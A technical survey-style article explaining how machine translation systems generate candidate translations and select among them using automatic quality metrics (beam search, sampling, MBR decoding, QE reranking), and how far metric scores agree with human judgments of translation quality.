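# Metric-guided decoding in machine translation and its risks for the people who receive the translations

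## How translation models produce candidates and how translations are scored

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one human language into another. Current systems use neural networks, some built only for translation and others general large language models (LLMs) that translate on request. A network can produce many translations of the same sentence, so the system needs a procedure for choosing which one the reader receives. In metric-guided decoding, the system uses an automatic quality metric (a program that scores translations) to choose among the model's possible outputs or to steer the model towards some of them. How well this works depends on which outputs the model generates and what the score measures.

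### Drawing a translation from probabilities

A translation model operates on tokens: words, or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary that often holds about 32,000 entries. Given the source sentence and the tokens produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the next token, including an end marker that closes the translation. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole translation y for the source x, which researchers usually write as a sum of logarithms:

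log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + … + log P(y_J | y₁ … y_{J−1}, x)

Here J is the number of tokens. Nobody can list every possible y. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne point out in their 2019 paper on neural machine translation (NMT), *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Decoding is the procedure that uses the probabilities to produce a translation without listing every possible one.

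Suppose a model is translating the German sentence *Es regnet stark* and assigns the following invented probabilities. To keep the calculations short, the end marker always follows the third token.

| Tokens so far | Next token and its probability |
|---|---|
| (none) | "It" 0.5; "Heavy" 0.4; thousands of others share 0.1, none above 0.01 |
| It | "rains" 0.6; "pours" 0.3 |
| It rains | "heavily" 0.6; "hard" 0.3 |
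| Heavy | "rain" 0.9 |
| Heavy rain | "falls" 0.9 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step. Here it picks "It", then "rains", then "heavily", and the result has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. It misses "Heavy rain falls", which has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324, because "Heavy" is less probable than "It" at the first step. Beam search keeps several unfinished translations at each step, and greedy decoding is the special case that keeps only one. With a beam of two, beam search keeps both "It" and "Heavy" after the first step. After the second, it keeps "Heavy rain" (0.36) and "It rains" (0.30) and drops "It pours" (0.15). After the third, "Heavy rain falls" has the highest probability.

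Beam search is still the usual choice. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) says that production systems still mostly use beams of 4 to 10, although it gives no count. No single width suits every language. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a model built for about 200 languages, and found that widening the beam to seven improved translation into about half of them.

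Beam search is poorly suited to producing a varied set of translations because its outputs tend to resemble one another (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*). Sampling gives more variety. The system draws each next token at random, in proportion to its probability, and can repeat the process to produce as many translations as needed. But plain sampling can also pick from the long tail of unlikely tokens. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) shows one step of an English–German translation at which all but five of the 32,000 tokens had a probability below 0.02, yet those unlikely tokens together held 21.4% of the probability. A random draw at that step would pick one of them about one time in five, and each sentence requires many draws.

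Epsilon sampling removes every token whose probability falls below a threshold ε, for example 0.02, and draws from the rest. In the rain example, it removes thousands of unlikely first tokens, leaving "It" with a 56% chance and "Heavy" with 44%. Three draws might give "It rains hard", "Heavy rain falls" and "It rains heavily". Older methods are less precise at removing unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens, however the probabilities are distributed. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, and in one case that Freitag and colleagues plot, reaching 90% took almost 400 tokens. All these methods also have a temperature setting. Raising it flattens the probabilities, which makes unusual choices more common.

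The candidate pool is the set of translations that a model generates for one source text, before one is selected. A single translation drawn at random from the pool is usually worse than the beam search output. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared the two methods on translation LLMs and found beam search slower but consistently better. Sampling is useful only if a later step selects a good translation from the pool.

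### Why the most probable translation need not be the best

Greedy decoding and beam search both rely on the assumption that a more probable translation is a better one. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this assumption fails. A German sentence reports that an outbreak came *mit Ansage*, an idiom for something one could see coming. Beam search translated the idiom literally as "with announcement", and the model assigned that translation a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably", and the same model assigned that version −18.1. If the logarithms are natural ones, the model assigned the wrong translation about four million times the probability of the right one. The literal version uses frequent words, which a model trained to predict text makes more probable.

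Beam search only approximates the mode, which is the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that is guaranteed to find it. Each added token can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can discard any unfinished translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model of the time. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was an empty string, meaning that the model produced the end marker immediately. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a word-overlap score explained below, while beam search with a beam of ten scored 30.3. The beam search failed to find the mode for 57.7% of the sentences, and these failures kept its translations usable. A stronger model from the same group still had an empty mode for 25.8% of the sentences.

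A translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer translations tend to be less probable. A translation of 20 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a total probability of about 0.0008. If the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. This should affect long sentences most, and for source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty. Dividing the log-probability by the length of the translation, a common remedy, restored sensible lengths. But on the subset of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could test it, exact search with this remedy scored 36.4 BLEU, below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with a beam of ten.

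They read the result as a failure of the models. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) instead blames the search for the mode, the most probable translation, which is called MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On the test sentences, the distinct samples together covered on average 6.9% to 9.1% of the probability for the German pairs and less than 1% for the others, because the models spread their probability over an enormous number of translations. The empty string appeared among the samples for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. When it appeared, it did so about once in the 1,000 samples, so an output can be the most probable and still be very rare. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the mode is close to arbitrary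 and that a good decoding method should take account of the whole distribution. In their tests, random samples also matched the sentence lengths and word frequencies of human translations better than beam search outputs did, which is evidence against the view that the models were broken.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give a further reason to doubt that better training alone would fix the problem. They argue that the most probable output (the mode) of even a perfectly trained model can be bad. The probability of a good translation of a long sentence is split among many possible wordings. A bad output that recurs in identical form in the training data, such as an empty line, can therefore become the most probable output even if it makes up a very small share of the examples.

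All the translation models in these experiments predate the use of LLMs for translation, and the experiments have been only partly repeated on LLMs. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, an early open LLM, with 1,000 general instructions as prompts. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The prompts were not a translation test set, and no exact search of an LLM on translation appears to have been published, so it is unknown how often an LLM's most probable translation is empty.

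Evidence is mixed on whether probability tracks quality in LLM translation. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Salute the Classic*, trained Llama2 models to translate from German and concluded that the old problem with beam search, in which wider beams gave worse translations, may not apply to LLMs. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, still found a gap between probability and quality. With TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B, an LLM specialised for translation, a beam of five did worse than using a metric to pick the best of ten samples. However, they evaluated the translations with a metric related to the one used to pick them, which weakens the comparison. On balance, the mismatch probably persists in LLMs in a milder form, and the percentages from 2019 should be applied only to the models of that year.

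Eikema and Aziz also measured how much choosing well from the pool could improve translations. They used an overlap metric to pick the sample that best matched the human translation. In the low-resource pairs, 5 to 10 samples were enough to beat beam search; on the English–German news test, it took 15 to 25. A working system has no human translation to compare against, so it has to estimate quality another way, usually through quality estimation (QE) reranking or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Both rely on automatic metrics.

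### Three kinds of metric

Developers first built these metrics to compare systems on test sets that already had a professional translation, called the reference. Different kinds of metric take different inputs.

| Kind | Examples | Input besides the candidate | Trained on human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | BLEU, chrF | Reference | No |
| Learned, reference-based | COMET, BLEURT, MetricX | Reference; for COMET also the source | Yes |
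| Quality estimation (QE) | CometKiwi, MetricX-QE | Source only | Yes |

BLEU counts how many of the candidate's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in the reference. It combines the four proportions by a geometric mean and lowers the score of translations that are too short. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. If the reference for the German sentence above is "It is raining hard", the candidate "Heavy rain falls" is a fair translation but scores close to zero on BLEU because it shares no whole word with the reference. chrF gives it some credit because both sentences contain the letters "rain". The chrF family is therefore the better choice for languages with rich inflection, where the same word can take many endings. But it still compares spelling, so a correct paraphrase can score lower than a wrong translation that reuses the reference's words.

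Learned metrics are neural networks that output a quality score. They agree with human judgments better than overlap metrics do, because they can give a high score to a translation whose wording and sentence structure differ from the reference. Quality estimation (QE) metrics don't need a reference translation, so a system can run them on a text that nobody has translated.

To train a learned metric, developers start with a language model already trained on text in many languages. BLEURT uses RemBERT, and COMET uses XLM-R. Developers then collect machine translations that people have rated, feed each one to the model with its reference (and the source, for COMET), and adjust the model's parameters until its output comes close to the human rating. The ratings for BLEURT and COMET are mostly direct assessments, in which a rater gives a translation one number for overall quality. They come largely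 from the annual evaluation campaigns of WMT, the field's main conference. Developers train QE metrics in a similar way, but without the reference.

A learned metric therefore predicts how raters would score a translation, and it is most trustworthy on translations like those they rated. Freitag and colleagues used two versions of BLEURT in 2021. The first was trained on ratings from 2015 to 2018 in 13 target languages. For the second, BLEURT's developers added another year of ratings and some artificial examples, including random pairs of unrelated sentences, to help the metric handle the very bad translations that candidate pools often contain. Language coverage is a harder problem. Hirak and colleagues considered COMET and MetricX too unreliable for low-resource languages and used a version of chrF for their comparison instead. Learned metrics also miss particular kinds of error in languages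 well covered by their training data.

### How MQM turns errors into a score

Checking a metric requires human judgments that are more careful than a single overall rating. The usual standard is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators compare the translation with its source, in the context of the document, and mark each error with a type and a severity. In the version that both Google studies used, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. If one annotator marks a major mistranslation, a slightly awkward phrase and a misplaced comma, that annotator's score for the sentence is 6.1. If a second annotator marks only the awkward phrase, the second score is 1, and the sentence's final score is the average, 3.55. A system's score is the average over all sentences, and lower is better.

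Freitag and colleagues (2023) report average error scores of 1.36 for beam search from English into German and 0.55 for a human translation of the same news texts. An average of 1 can mean a minor error in every sentence or a serious error in every fifth, and the difference matters to a reader who acts on the text. The averages also depend on who marks the errors. The same human translation scored 0.388 in the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, which used a separate group of translators as annotators. A difference between two systems is therefore meaningful when the same annotators scored both, but a gap of this size between studies may come from the annotators alone.

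## Two ways to select a translation by its score

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the candidate translations with one another and selects the one that agrees best with the rest. Quality estimation (QE) reranking scores each candidate against the source text alone and selects the one with the highest score. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT translation campaigns used this kind of selection, either to produce their output or to build training data.

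### Agreement within the pool

MBR decoding is older than neural translation. Shankar Kumar and William Byrne applied it to the statistical translation systems of 2004. In decision theory, risk means expected loss, and their rule chooses the translation with the smallest expected loss. Current papers usually turn the rule round and look for the largest expected utility, with a quality metric supplying the utility:

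MBR score of y = [u(y, y₁) + u(y, y₂) + … + u(y, y_N)] / N

Here y₁ to y_N are translations sampled from the model, and u(y, y_j) is the metric's score for candidate y when y_j, called a pseudo-reference, replaces the human reference. The metric used to choose the translation is called the utility metric. Any reference-based metric, such as BLEU or COMET, can be used.

Samples drawn directly from the model appear in proportion to their probability, so the average estimates how well y would score against everything the model might have produced, with more probable translations counting more. Eikema and Aziz recommended using the whole distribution in this way. Beam search returns each translation only once, however probable it is, so an average over its output loses this weighting. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* notes that pools from beam search or nucleus sampling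 give a biased estimate, although its experiments use both. The method also assumes that the model is good on average, because otherwise its samples make poor references.

In the usual set-up, the same N translations serve as candidates and as pseudo-references. The metric scores every pair, so MBR needs N² metric calls, or 10,000 for a pool of 100. A smaller set of pseudo-references can be enough. Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Power of Source*, generated 400 English–German candidates per sentence and ran MBR twice, once with all 400 as pseudo-references and once with 17 selected by a QE metric. On XCOMET, a later learned metric, the run with 400 scored 85.74 and the run with 17 scored 85.88. Scoring the pairs took 6,800 metric calls with the smaller set, instead of 160,000.

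### Agreement with the source

For a source text x, QE reranking selects the candidate y with the highest QE(x, y). This takes N metric calls, one per candidate, and no candidate's score depends on the others.

MBR with BLEU or chrF does not use the source when selecting a translation. MBR with COMET includes some direct check on the meaning, because COMET compares the translation with the source as well as with the pseudo-reference.

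### A worked example

A German notice says that a meeting begins at *15 Uhr* (3 p.m.). The model produces three candidate translations, and C has the wrong hour. The scores in the table are invented.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | MBR average | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "starts at 3 p.m." | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.84 |
| B: "begins at 3 p.m." | 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.86 |
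| C: "starts at 5 p.m." | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.85 |

MBR selects A, which is the most similar to the other candidates because it has the same hour as B and the same verb as C. B is just as accurate but has less in common with the others. QE reranking selects B, which is also correct, but B scores only 0.01 higher than C, which gives the wrong hour, 5 p.m. C also scores higher than A, so if B were not in the pool, the reader would receive C.

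Now suppose that the model often misreads *15 Uhr*, and five samples contain A once, B once and C three times. The MBR averages become:

- A: (1 + 0.95 + 3 × 0.90) / 5 = 0.93
- B: (0.95 + 1 + 3 × 0.85) / 5 = 0.90
- C: (0.90 + 0.85 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 0.95

C wins with the wrong hour because its three copies raise one another's scores. With only two copies, C would tie with A. Several different sentences that all say 5 p.m. would have much the same effect. The copies don't change the QE scores, so QE reranking still selects B.

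MBR is therefore most vulnerable to mistakes that the model makes often. A mistake that appears in one of 200 samples gets little support from the other 199, but QE reranking can select that sample if the metric overrates it. If every candidate wrongly gives the time as 5 p.m., neither method can select the correct time.

### Several features, then several stages

A system can combine several scores instead of using only one. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* tests a version that gives each candidate a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_Kf_K, where the features f are four QE metrics and the translation model's own log-probability. An optimisation procedure called MERT sets the weights in advance. Using a validation set with human references, it adjusts one weight at a time and keeps the values that give the best score on a reference-based metric such as COMET. At translation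 time, the system needs only the features and the finished weights.

Suppose that the log-probabilities in the example are −2.0 for A, −2.5 for B and −2.4 for C, and that the system adds 0.05 times the log-probability to each QE score. The totals are then 0.740 for A, 0.735 for B and 0.730 for C. This moves C, the translation with the wrong hour, from second place to last. C could equally have moved to first if the translation model had assigned "5 p.m." a higher probability.

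For a large English–German model, selection with a single QE metric raised the COMET score from 0.580 to 0.601, but BLEU fell from 36.0 to 29.8. The weighted version, tuned for COMET, reached a COMET score of 0.628, and BLEU fell only to 34.3. Human raters also preferred its translations to those selected with the single metric. The weighted version does not use COMET to score candidates during translation, but tuning for COMET determined how much each feature counts.

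The same study also ran the two methods in sequence. A weighted reranker orders the N candidates, and MBR then chooses among the top M. The first pass avoids most of MBR's computation and removes bad translations from the set of pseudo-references, but it can also remove good ones, since the QE metrics determine which translations remain. If the system in the meeting example kept the two candidates with the highest QE scores, it would discard A, which MBR would have chosen, and B and C would tie. On the large English–German model, the combination had the highest COMET score of any method, 0.642. Some advantage on that metric was to be expected, because the study used COMET both to tune the reranker and to make the final choice with MBR.

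### More than one version of the source

MBR gains reliability by averaging over many pseudo-references, whereas QE reranking compares each candidate with only one source sentence. Lyu and colleagues add averaging to QE with source-based MBR, which generates several paraphrases of the source sentence, scores each candidate against all of them with a QE metric, and selects the candidate with the highest average. QE reranking is the special case in which the original sentence is the only one used.

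For the meeting notice, the set might contain *Die Besprechung beginnt um 15 Uhr* and *Beginn der Besprechung: 15 Uhr*. If C scored high because of an accident of the original wording, averaging will lower the score. But if the QE metric barely changes its score for wrong numbers in any sentence, C will score well against every paraphrase and averaging will change nothing.

Lyu and colleagues used the original sentence plus 16 paraphrases from a language model that they had fine-tuned for the purpose. They tested two English–German systems, one trained on 55.4 million sentence pairs and one on 0.44 million, and scored the results with XCOMET:

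| Method | Large training set | Small training set |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, beam of five | 84.89 | 60.29 |
| MBR with COMET, 400 candidates | 85.74 | 63.79 |
| QE reranking, 400 candidates | 86.48 | 65.63 |
| Source-based MBR with paraphrases, 400 candidates | 86.73 | 66.36 |

Most of the improvement over beam search comes from QE reranking. The paraphrases add 0.25 points in one case and 0.73 in the other. Both differences are statistically significant, though without correction for multiple comparisons. With TowerInstruct-13B, a translation LLM, source-based MBR again beat QE reranking but only roughly matched standard MBR. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the LLM's better samples, which make better pseudo-references.

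They also tried getting extra source sentences with fewer resources, by translating the model's most probable output back into the source language. This did worse than plain QE reranking on the two systems in the table, although it helped with the LLM. A likely weakness is that an error in the first translation carries over into the new source sentences. If the most probable output is "starts at 5 p.m.", the back-translations will contain *17 Uhr*, and the wrong candidate will match them perfectly.

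### Both directions of the metric

Reference-based metrics take two texts in fixed roles, and swapping the roles can change the score. BLEU's penalty for short translations, for example, has no counterpart for long ones, so it matters which of the two texts is the candidate. Ordinary MBR uses only one direction. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use both. Their rule delivers the candidate h with the largest value of this sum over the pseudo-references r:

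Σ √( P(r | h)^α · P(h)^β · P(h | r)^γ · P(r)^δ )

The conditional terms are shares of metric scores, not probabilities from the translation model, despite the notation. P(h | r) is the score of candidate h against pseudo-reference r, divided by the total score of all candidates against r. In the meeting example, A, B and C score 0.95, 1 and 0.85 against B, for a total of 2.80, so their shares are about 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30. P(r | h) is calculated the same way with the roles of h and r swapped. The priors P(h) and P(r) give some candidates or some pseudo-references more weight from the start.

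The exponents control how much each term counts. When all four are zero, the metric does not affect the ranking, and Sakai and colleagues equate this case with ordinary search for the most probable translation. Standard MBR keeps only γ and δ nonzero. Sakai and colleagues set both to 1 and ignore the square root, but the root is inside the sum and can change the ranking, so both must be 2 for an exact match.

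Sakai and colleagues tried nine values between 0 and 2 for each exponent, on 12 test cases between English and German, Japanese or Chinese. M2M100, a small multilingual translation model, produced 256 candidates for each sentence. The best settings depended mainly on the metric. Giving more weight to the swapped direction lowered the results for BLEU and chrF, and for COMET once α passed 0.25. For BERTScore, a metric that compares the words of two texts by their vector representations, more weight helped up to an α of about 1.25 or 1.5. Because they evaluated each system with the same metric that had selected its translations, their results show how to raise that metric's score, but not whether readers would find the translations better.

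### Scoring a translation while it grows

All the methods so far score candidates only after they are complete. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (Koneru, Huck and colleagues, 2025) instead applies QE during generation. It is a different paper from the 2022 study of reranking and MBR, which has a similar title.

One example shows why waiting to rerank finished translations can be too late. An English paragraph begins with "Department of Homeland Security", which should become *Ministerium für Innere Sicherheit*. At the step that decided the capitalisation, the five most probable tokens included *Inn* and *Inner*, both of which lead to the right translation. But the probability was split between these two, so the wrong lower-case *inn* was the most probable token. All 25 translations from a beam search of width 25 began with an error, so a reranker had no correct one to choose.

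Ordinary QE metrics are unreliable on half-finished sentences because they are trained on complete translations. Koneru and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Tower-7B, a translation LLM, to label each token of a translation as good or bad from the source and the preceding tokens alone. The training labels come from MQM annotations, which mark whole words or phrases as errors. This is too coarse for single tokens. If a translation has "played" where "play" is correct, for example, the first few letters are still right. So the researchers label the last token of each marked error as bad and ignore the error's other tokens in training.

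Generation then goes as follows:

1. The translation model extends each of five unfinished translations with its five most probable next tokens, which gives 25 partial translations.
2. The QE model computes, for each of these, the average log-probability that its tokens are good.
3. The system combines this with the translation model's own average log-probability, as α × translation score + (1 − α) × QE score.
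4. The five partial translations with the highest combined scores go on to the next step.

The metric now helps determine which translations are in the pool, as well as choosing among them. In the meeting example, the decision between "3" and "5" would come directly after "starts at". A QE model that scores the wrong hour lower can remove it at that point, even if every likely continuation would have contained 5 p.m. But if the model scores the wrong hour higher, it can remove the correct one from all five translations, and a later check could not recover it.

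On the English–German test set from WMT 2023, the method reduced the MetricX error score to 2.12, compared with 2.37 for choosing among 25 beam search outputs with a strong QE metric. XCOMET rose from 87.79 to 88.95. From Chinese into English, the improvement on MetricX was much smaller, from 2.30 to 2.26. The German test set consists of paragraphs and the Chinese one of sentences, which explains at least part of the difference. When Koneru and colleagues split the English paragraphs into sentences, the advantage on XCOMET shrank from 1.16 points to 0.38. A long text has more places where a translation can go wrong, and 25 finished versions cover a smaller share of the possible combinations.

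The evidence comes only from automatic metrics. Two metrics show the improvement, which makes it less likely that the method merely suits one of them, but both metrics and the QE model were trained with MQM annotations. The QE model's rank correlation with human scores was 0.34, compared with 0.42 for the best metric that scores complete sentences and 0.17 for the translation model's log-probability. The QE model also ignores the severity of errors, so a wrong hour and a clumsy preposition both count simply as bad tokens. Koneru and colleagues estimate that the method roughly doubles the time needed to generate a translation.

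### What selection costs

The number of metric calls differs widely between these methods. The counts in the table are based on 200 candidates, four QE metrics for weighted reranking, a shortlist of 50 for the two-stage method, and 17 versions of the source for source-based MBR.

| Method | What the metric compares | Metric calls |
|---|---|---|
| QE reranking | Candidate and source | 200 |
| Weighted reranking | Candidate and source, by four metrics | 800 |
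| Weighted reranking, then MBR | As above, then the best 50 with one another | 3,300 |
| Source-based MBR | Candidate and 17 versions of the source | 3,400 |
| Standard MBR | Every pair of candidates | 40,000 |
| Noisy-channel MBR | Every pair, in both directions | 40,000 |
| QE during generation | Partial translation and source | 25 per token |

Noisy-channel MBR needs no extra calls because a full comparison of the pool with itself already contains both directions.

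With LLMs, however, scoring no longer takes most of the time. Chen and colleagues timed MBR with 512 candidates on three current models and two graphics processors. Generating the candidates took 53.5 seconds per text segment on average, and scoring them with COMET took 1.4 seconds. Two earlier methods for reducing pairwise comparisons cut the scoring time to 0.53 and 0.33 seconds, which made the whole process at most 5% faster. A system has to generate fewer candidates to save substantial time.

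### How many candidates are enough

A larger pool helps only if it adds good translations. In the 2022 experiments, selecting from plain samples mostly did far worse than ordinary beam search, even with up to 200 candidates. Pools from nucleus sampling or beam search gave much better results on COMET. Later studies with large pools often use epsilon sampling for the same reason.

In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) measured how the benefit of more candidates varies from sentence to sentence. They used four LLMs to translate 960 English sentences into Spanish, Russian and German, drawing 1,024 translations for each sentence. The LLMs were three sizes of the general-purpose Qwen3 and TowerPlus-2B, which specialises in translation. They used COMET-22 for MBR and CometKiwi-22 for reranking. To estimate the result of a smaller pool of n candidates, they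 took n of the 1,024 at random, used the method to select one, scored it against a human reference with COMET-22, and averaged the scores over 20 draws.

For each sentence, the total gain is the difference between the average score with 1,024 candidates and the average score with one. If a sentence's average score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, its total gain is 0.10, and it has 95% of that gain once the score reaches 0.895. With TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of the sentences had at least 95% of their gain at 128 candidates. The rest were still improving, some of them well beyond 128 candidates.

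The benefit varies widely between sentences. With Qwen3-8B, going from 8 candidates to 256 raised the mean COMET-22 score by only about 0.01 with either method. But for the tenth of sentences that gained most, the increase was 0.05 to 0.08 with MBR and 0.08 to 0.10 with reranking. The smallest Qwen3 model gained more on average, between 0.02 and 0.04, because a weaker model's single translation leaves more room for improvement.

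Knowing in advance which sentences need a large pool would save a lot of computation. The best early sign was the model's uncertainty about its next token during greedy decoding. For TowerPlus-2B with MBR, this uncertainty predicted a sentence's total gain fairly well (rank correlation 0.69) but hardly predicted the number of candidates needed to reach it (0.13). Once the system has generated some candidates, their diversity is a better guide. For MBR, pools whose translations differed more in meaning, as measured by COMET-22, gained more from further sampling.

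All the MBR gains in this study are gains on COMET-22, which also selected the translations. Comparing the output with a human reference reduces this circularity but does not remove it, because the metric favours the same kinds of translation when it selects and when it evaluates. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues acknowledge this and checked part of it with the smallest Qwen3 model and up to 128 candidates. When they measured the gains with a version of XCOMET instead, the correlation with the model's uncertainty dropped from 0.49 to 0.27. They describe the reranking experiments as free of the problem because one metric selected the translations and another evaluated them. That is generous, since CometKiwi-22 and COMET-22 come from the same family. The figure of 60% at 128 candidates therefore shows when COMET-22 scores stop rising, which might not be when human readers stop seeing improvement.

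### Stopping early

Chen and colleagues' method, QUIT, adds candidates to the pool eight at a time and records the best selection score after each batch. After eight batches, it compares the highest and lowest of the eight recorded scores. If they differ by no more than 0.001, it stops and returns the current choice. Otherwise, it starts a new window of eight batches, up to a limit of 512 candidates.

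On 19 language pairs, this made MBR 1.47 to 2.66 times as fast as with the full pool, and QE reranking 3.43 to 4.12 times as fast. Most of the automatic evaluation scores were statistically equivalent to those of the full pool, within a margin of 0.05 standard deviations. On average, MBR stopped after about 252 candidates and QE reranking after about 129. MBR takes longer to settle on a best score because every new sample is also a new pseudo-reference, which shifts the scores of all the others. In QE reranking, existing scores stay fixed, so the best score changes only when a better candidate arrives.

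A stable score is only a rough sign that further search is pointless, because a score can hold steady over one window and still rise later. Chen and colleagues tested how well stability ranks sentences by how much their quality will still change. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, it reached about 0.35 for MBR and 0.17 for QE reranking, with quality measured by XCOMET. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used a similar signal to choose which sentences should go from 8 candidates to 256, and it did worse than diversity or the model's uncertainty.

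For QE reranking, it is also unclear whether matching the full pool is the right goal. Adding candidates can never lower the best QE score, but other metrics did not always improve with it. With Hy-MT2, a translation LLM, on the WMT 2024 test set, the full pool of 512 had an average QE score of 0.837. A version of QUIT with a shorter window, which stopped after about 57 candidates on average across the study, scored 0.829. The smaller pool scored higher on chrF++, a variant of chrF, with 48.8 against 47.7. It also did better on GEMBA, which prompts an LLM to mark errors in the style of MQM, with an average penalty of 2.03 points against 2.37. With Qwen3-8B, the full pool again had the lower chrF++ score but did better on GEMBA and XCOMET. The extra candidates reliably raised the QE score used for selection, but whether they improved the translation depended on the model and the evaluation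 metric.

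## When a higher score does not mean a better translation

Selection reliably finds a candidate with a high score. The reader benefits only if people would also judge that candidate to be better than the translation the system would otherwise have delivered. The case for metric-guided decoding therefore rests on three premises:

1. The metric agrees with people about ordinary translations, such as the outputs of different systems on a test set.
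2. It still agrees with them when it compares several candidates that one model has produced for one sentence.
3. It still agrees with them about the candidates that it scores highest.

Each premise requires more of the metric than the last. Most published evidence that metrics are reliable concerns ordinary translations, because the WMT campaigns collect human ratings of system outputs every year.

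### Agreement on ordinary translations

Metrics are better at ranking whole systems than at ranking single translations. A system's score is an average over hundreds of segments (sentences or short passages), so many errors in the individual scores cancel out. Decoding chooses one translation of one segment, so there is no average to cancel the errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared metrics with MQM annotations and found that agreement was generally much lower on segments than on systems, though still statistically significant. The gap has not closed since. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), large LLMs performed strongly at ranking systems, but older reference-based metrics outperformed them on individual segments.

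Learned metrics can also work in languages for which they had no training ratings. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), MetricX and COMET agreed significantly with human judgments of translations into and out of Esperanto, although their developers had not used Esperanto in the final stage of training. BLEU was close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto. In a manual comparison in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, the metrics matched human judgment in most cases but gave much too high a score when only the key word of a sentence was wrong.

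QE metrics have a weaker record on whole documents. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares the metrics' rankings of nine systems with a human ranking and reports Kendall's tau values between 0.22 and 0.39. A tau of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship. The systems' average QE scores covered about 3% to 6% of the metric's scale, so a small change in a score could reverse the order of two systems.

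On ordinary translations, the premise holds reasonably well for learned metrics that use a reference. It holds less well for QE metrics, which many selection methods use because these metrics don't require pseudo-references.

### Agreement on candidates for the same sentence

A metric's scores can correlate with human ratings across a whole test set and still be of little use for choosing between translations of one sentence. Suppose a metric gives a low score to every translation of a long sentence and a high score to every translation of a short one. Translations of long sentences tend to contain more errors, so the scores will correlate with human ratings. But all the candidates for a given sentence will get much the same score.

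Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, measured how a metric's agreement with human ratings changes when it is calculated only among translations of the same source text. They used MQM annotations of translations by the English-to-German systems at WMT 2023. They first calculated the rank correlation over all translations together, then calculated it separately for each source text and averaged the results. Finally, they repeated the per-source calculation on source texts for which no system had made a major error.

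| Metric | All translations | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| CometKiwi (QE) | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| MetricX-23-QE (QE) | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| GEMBA-MQM (prompted LLM) | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The learned metrics lose between a fifth and a third of their correlation when all the translations are of the same source. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train most metrics to predict the quality of one translation at a time, without the alternatives. BLEU's correlation improves, probably because it was designed to compare translations of the same text. The QE metrics do about as well here as the reference-based ones, which is encouraging for QE reranking.

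These figures probably overstate how well the metrics work for decoding. The translations came from different systems, which differ more in quality than samples from one model usually do, and large differences are easier to rank. The human ratings are imperfect too. Annotators rated each translation individually, and Agrawal and colleagues note that the ratings might change if annotators compared several translations at once. WMT (2026) does this to some extent by showing annotators three model outputs at the same time. These ratings should be closer to the choice a decoder has to make.

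Metric scores correlate least with human scores when every translation is free of major errors. Part of the drop is statistical, because many of these translations have equal or nearly equal human scores. The drop also matters less to the reader, since even the worst choice contains only minor errors. It is more important when a bad candidate gets the highest metric score in a pool that also contains good ones.

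### Metric bias

Selection favours candidates that the metric overrates. A candidate can get the highest score in the pool because it is good or because the metric overrates it, and usually both contribute. Metric bias is the overestimate of a translation's quality that results from using the metric to select it. It appears when the third premise fails, and it can appear even in a metric that ranks ordinary translations well. Some papers call it metric overfitting or reward hacking.

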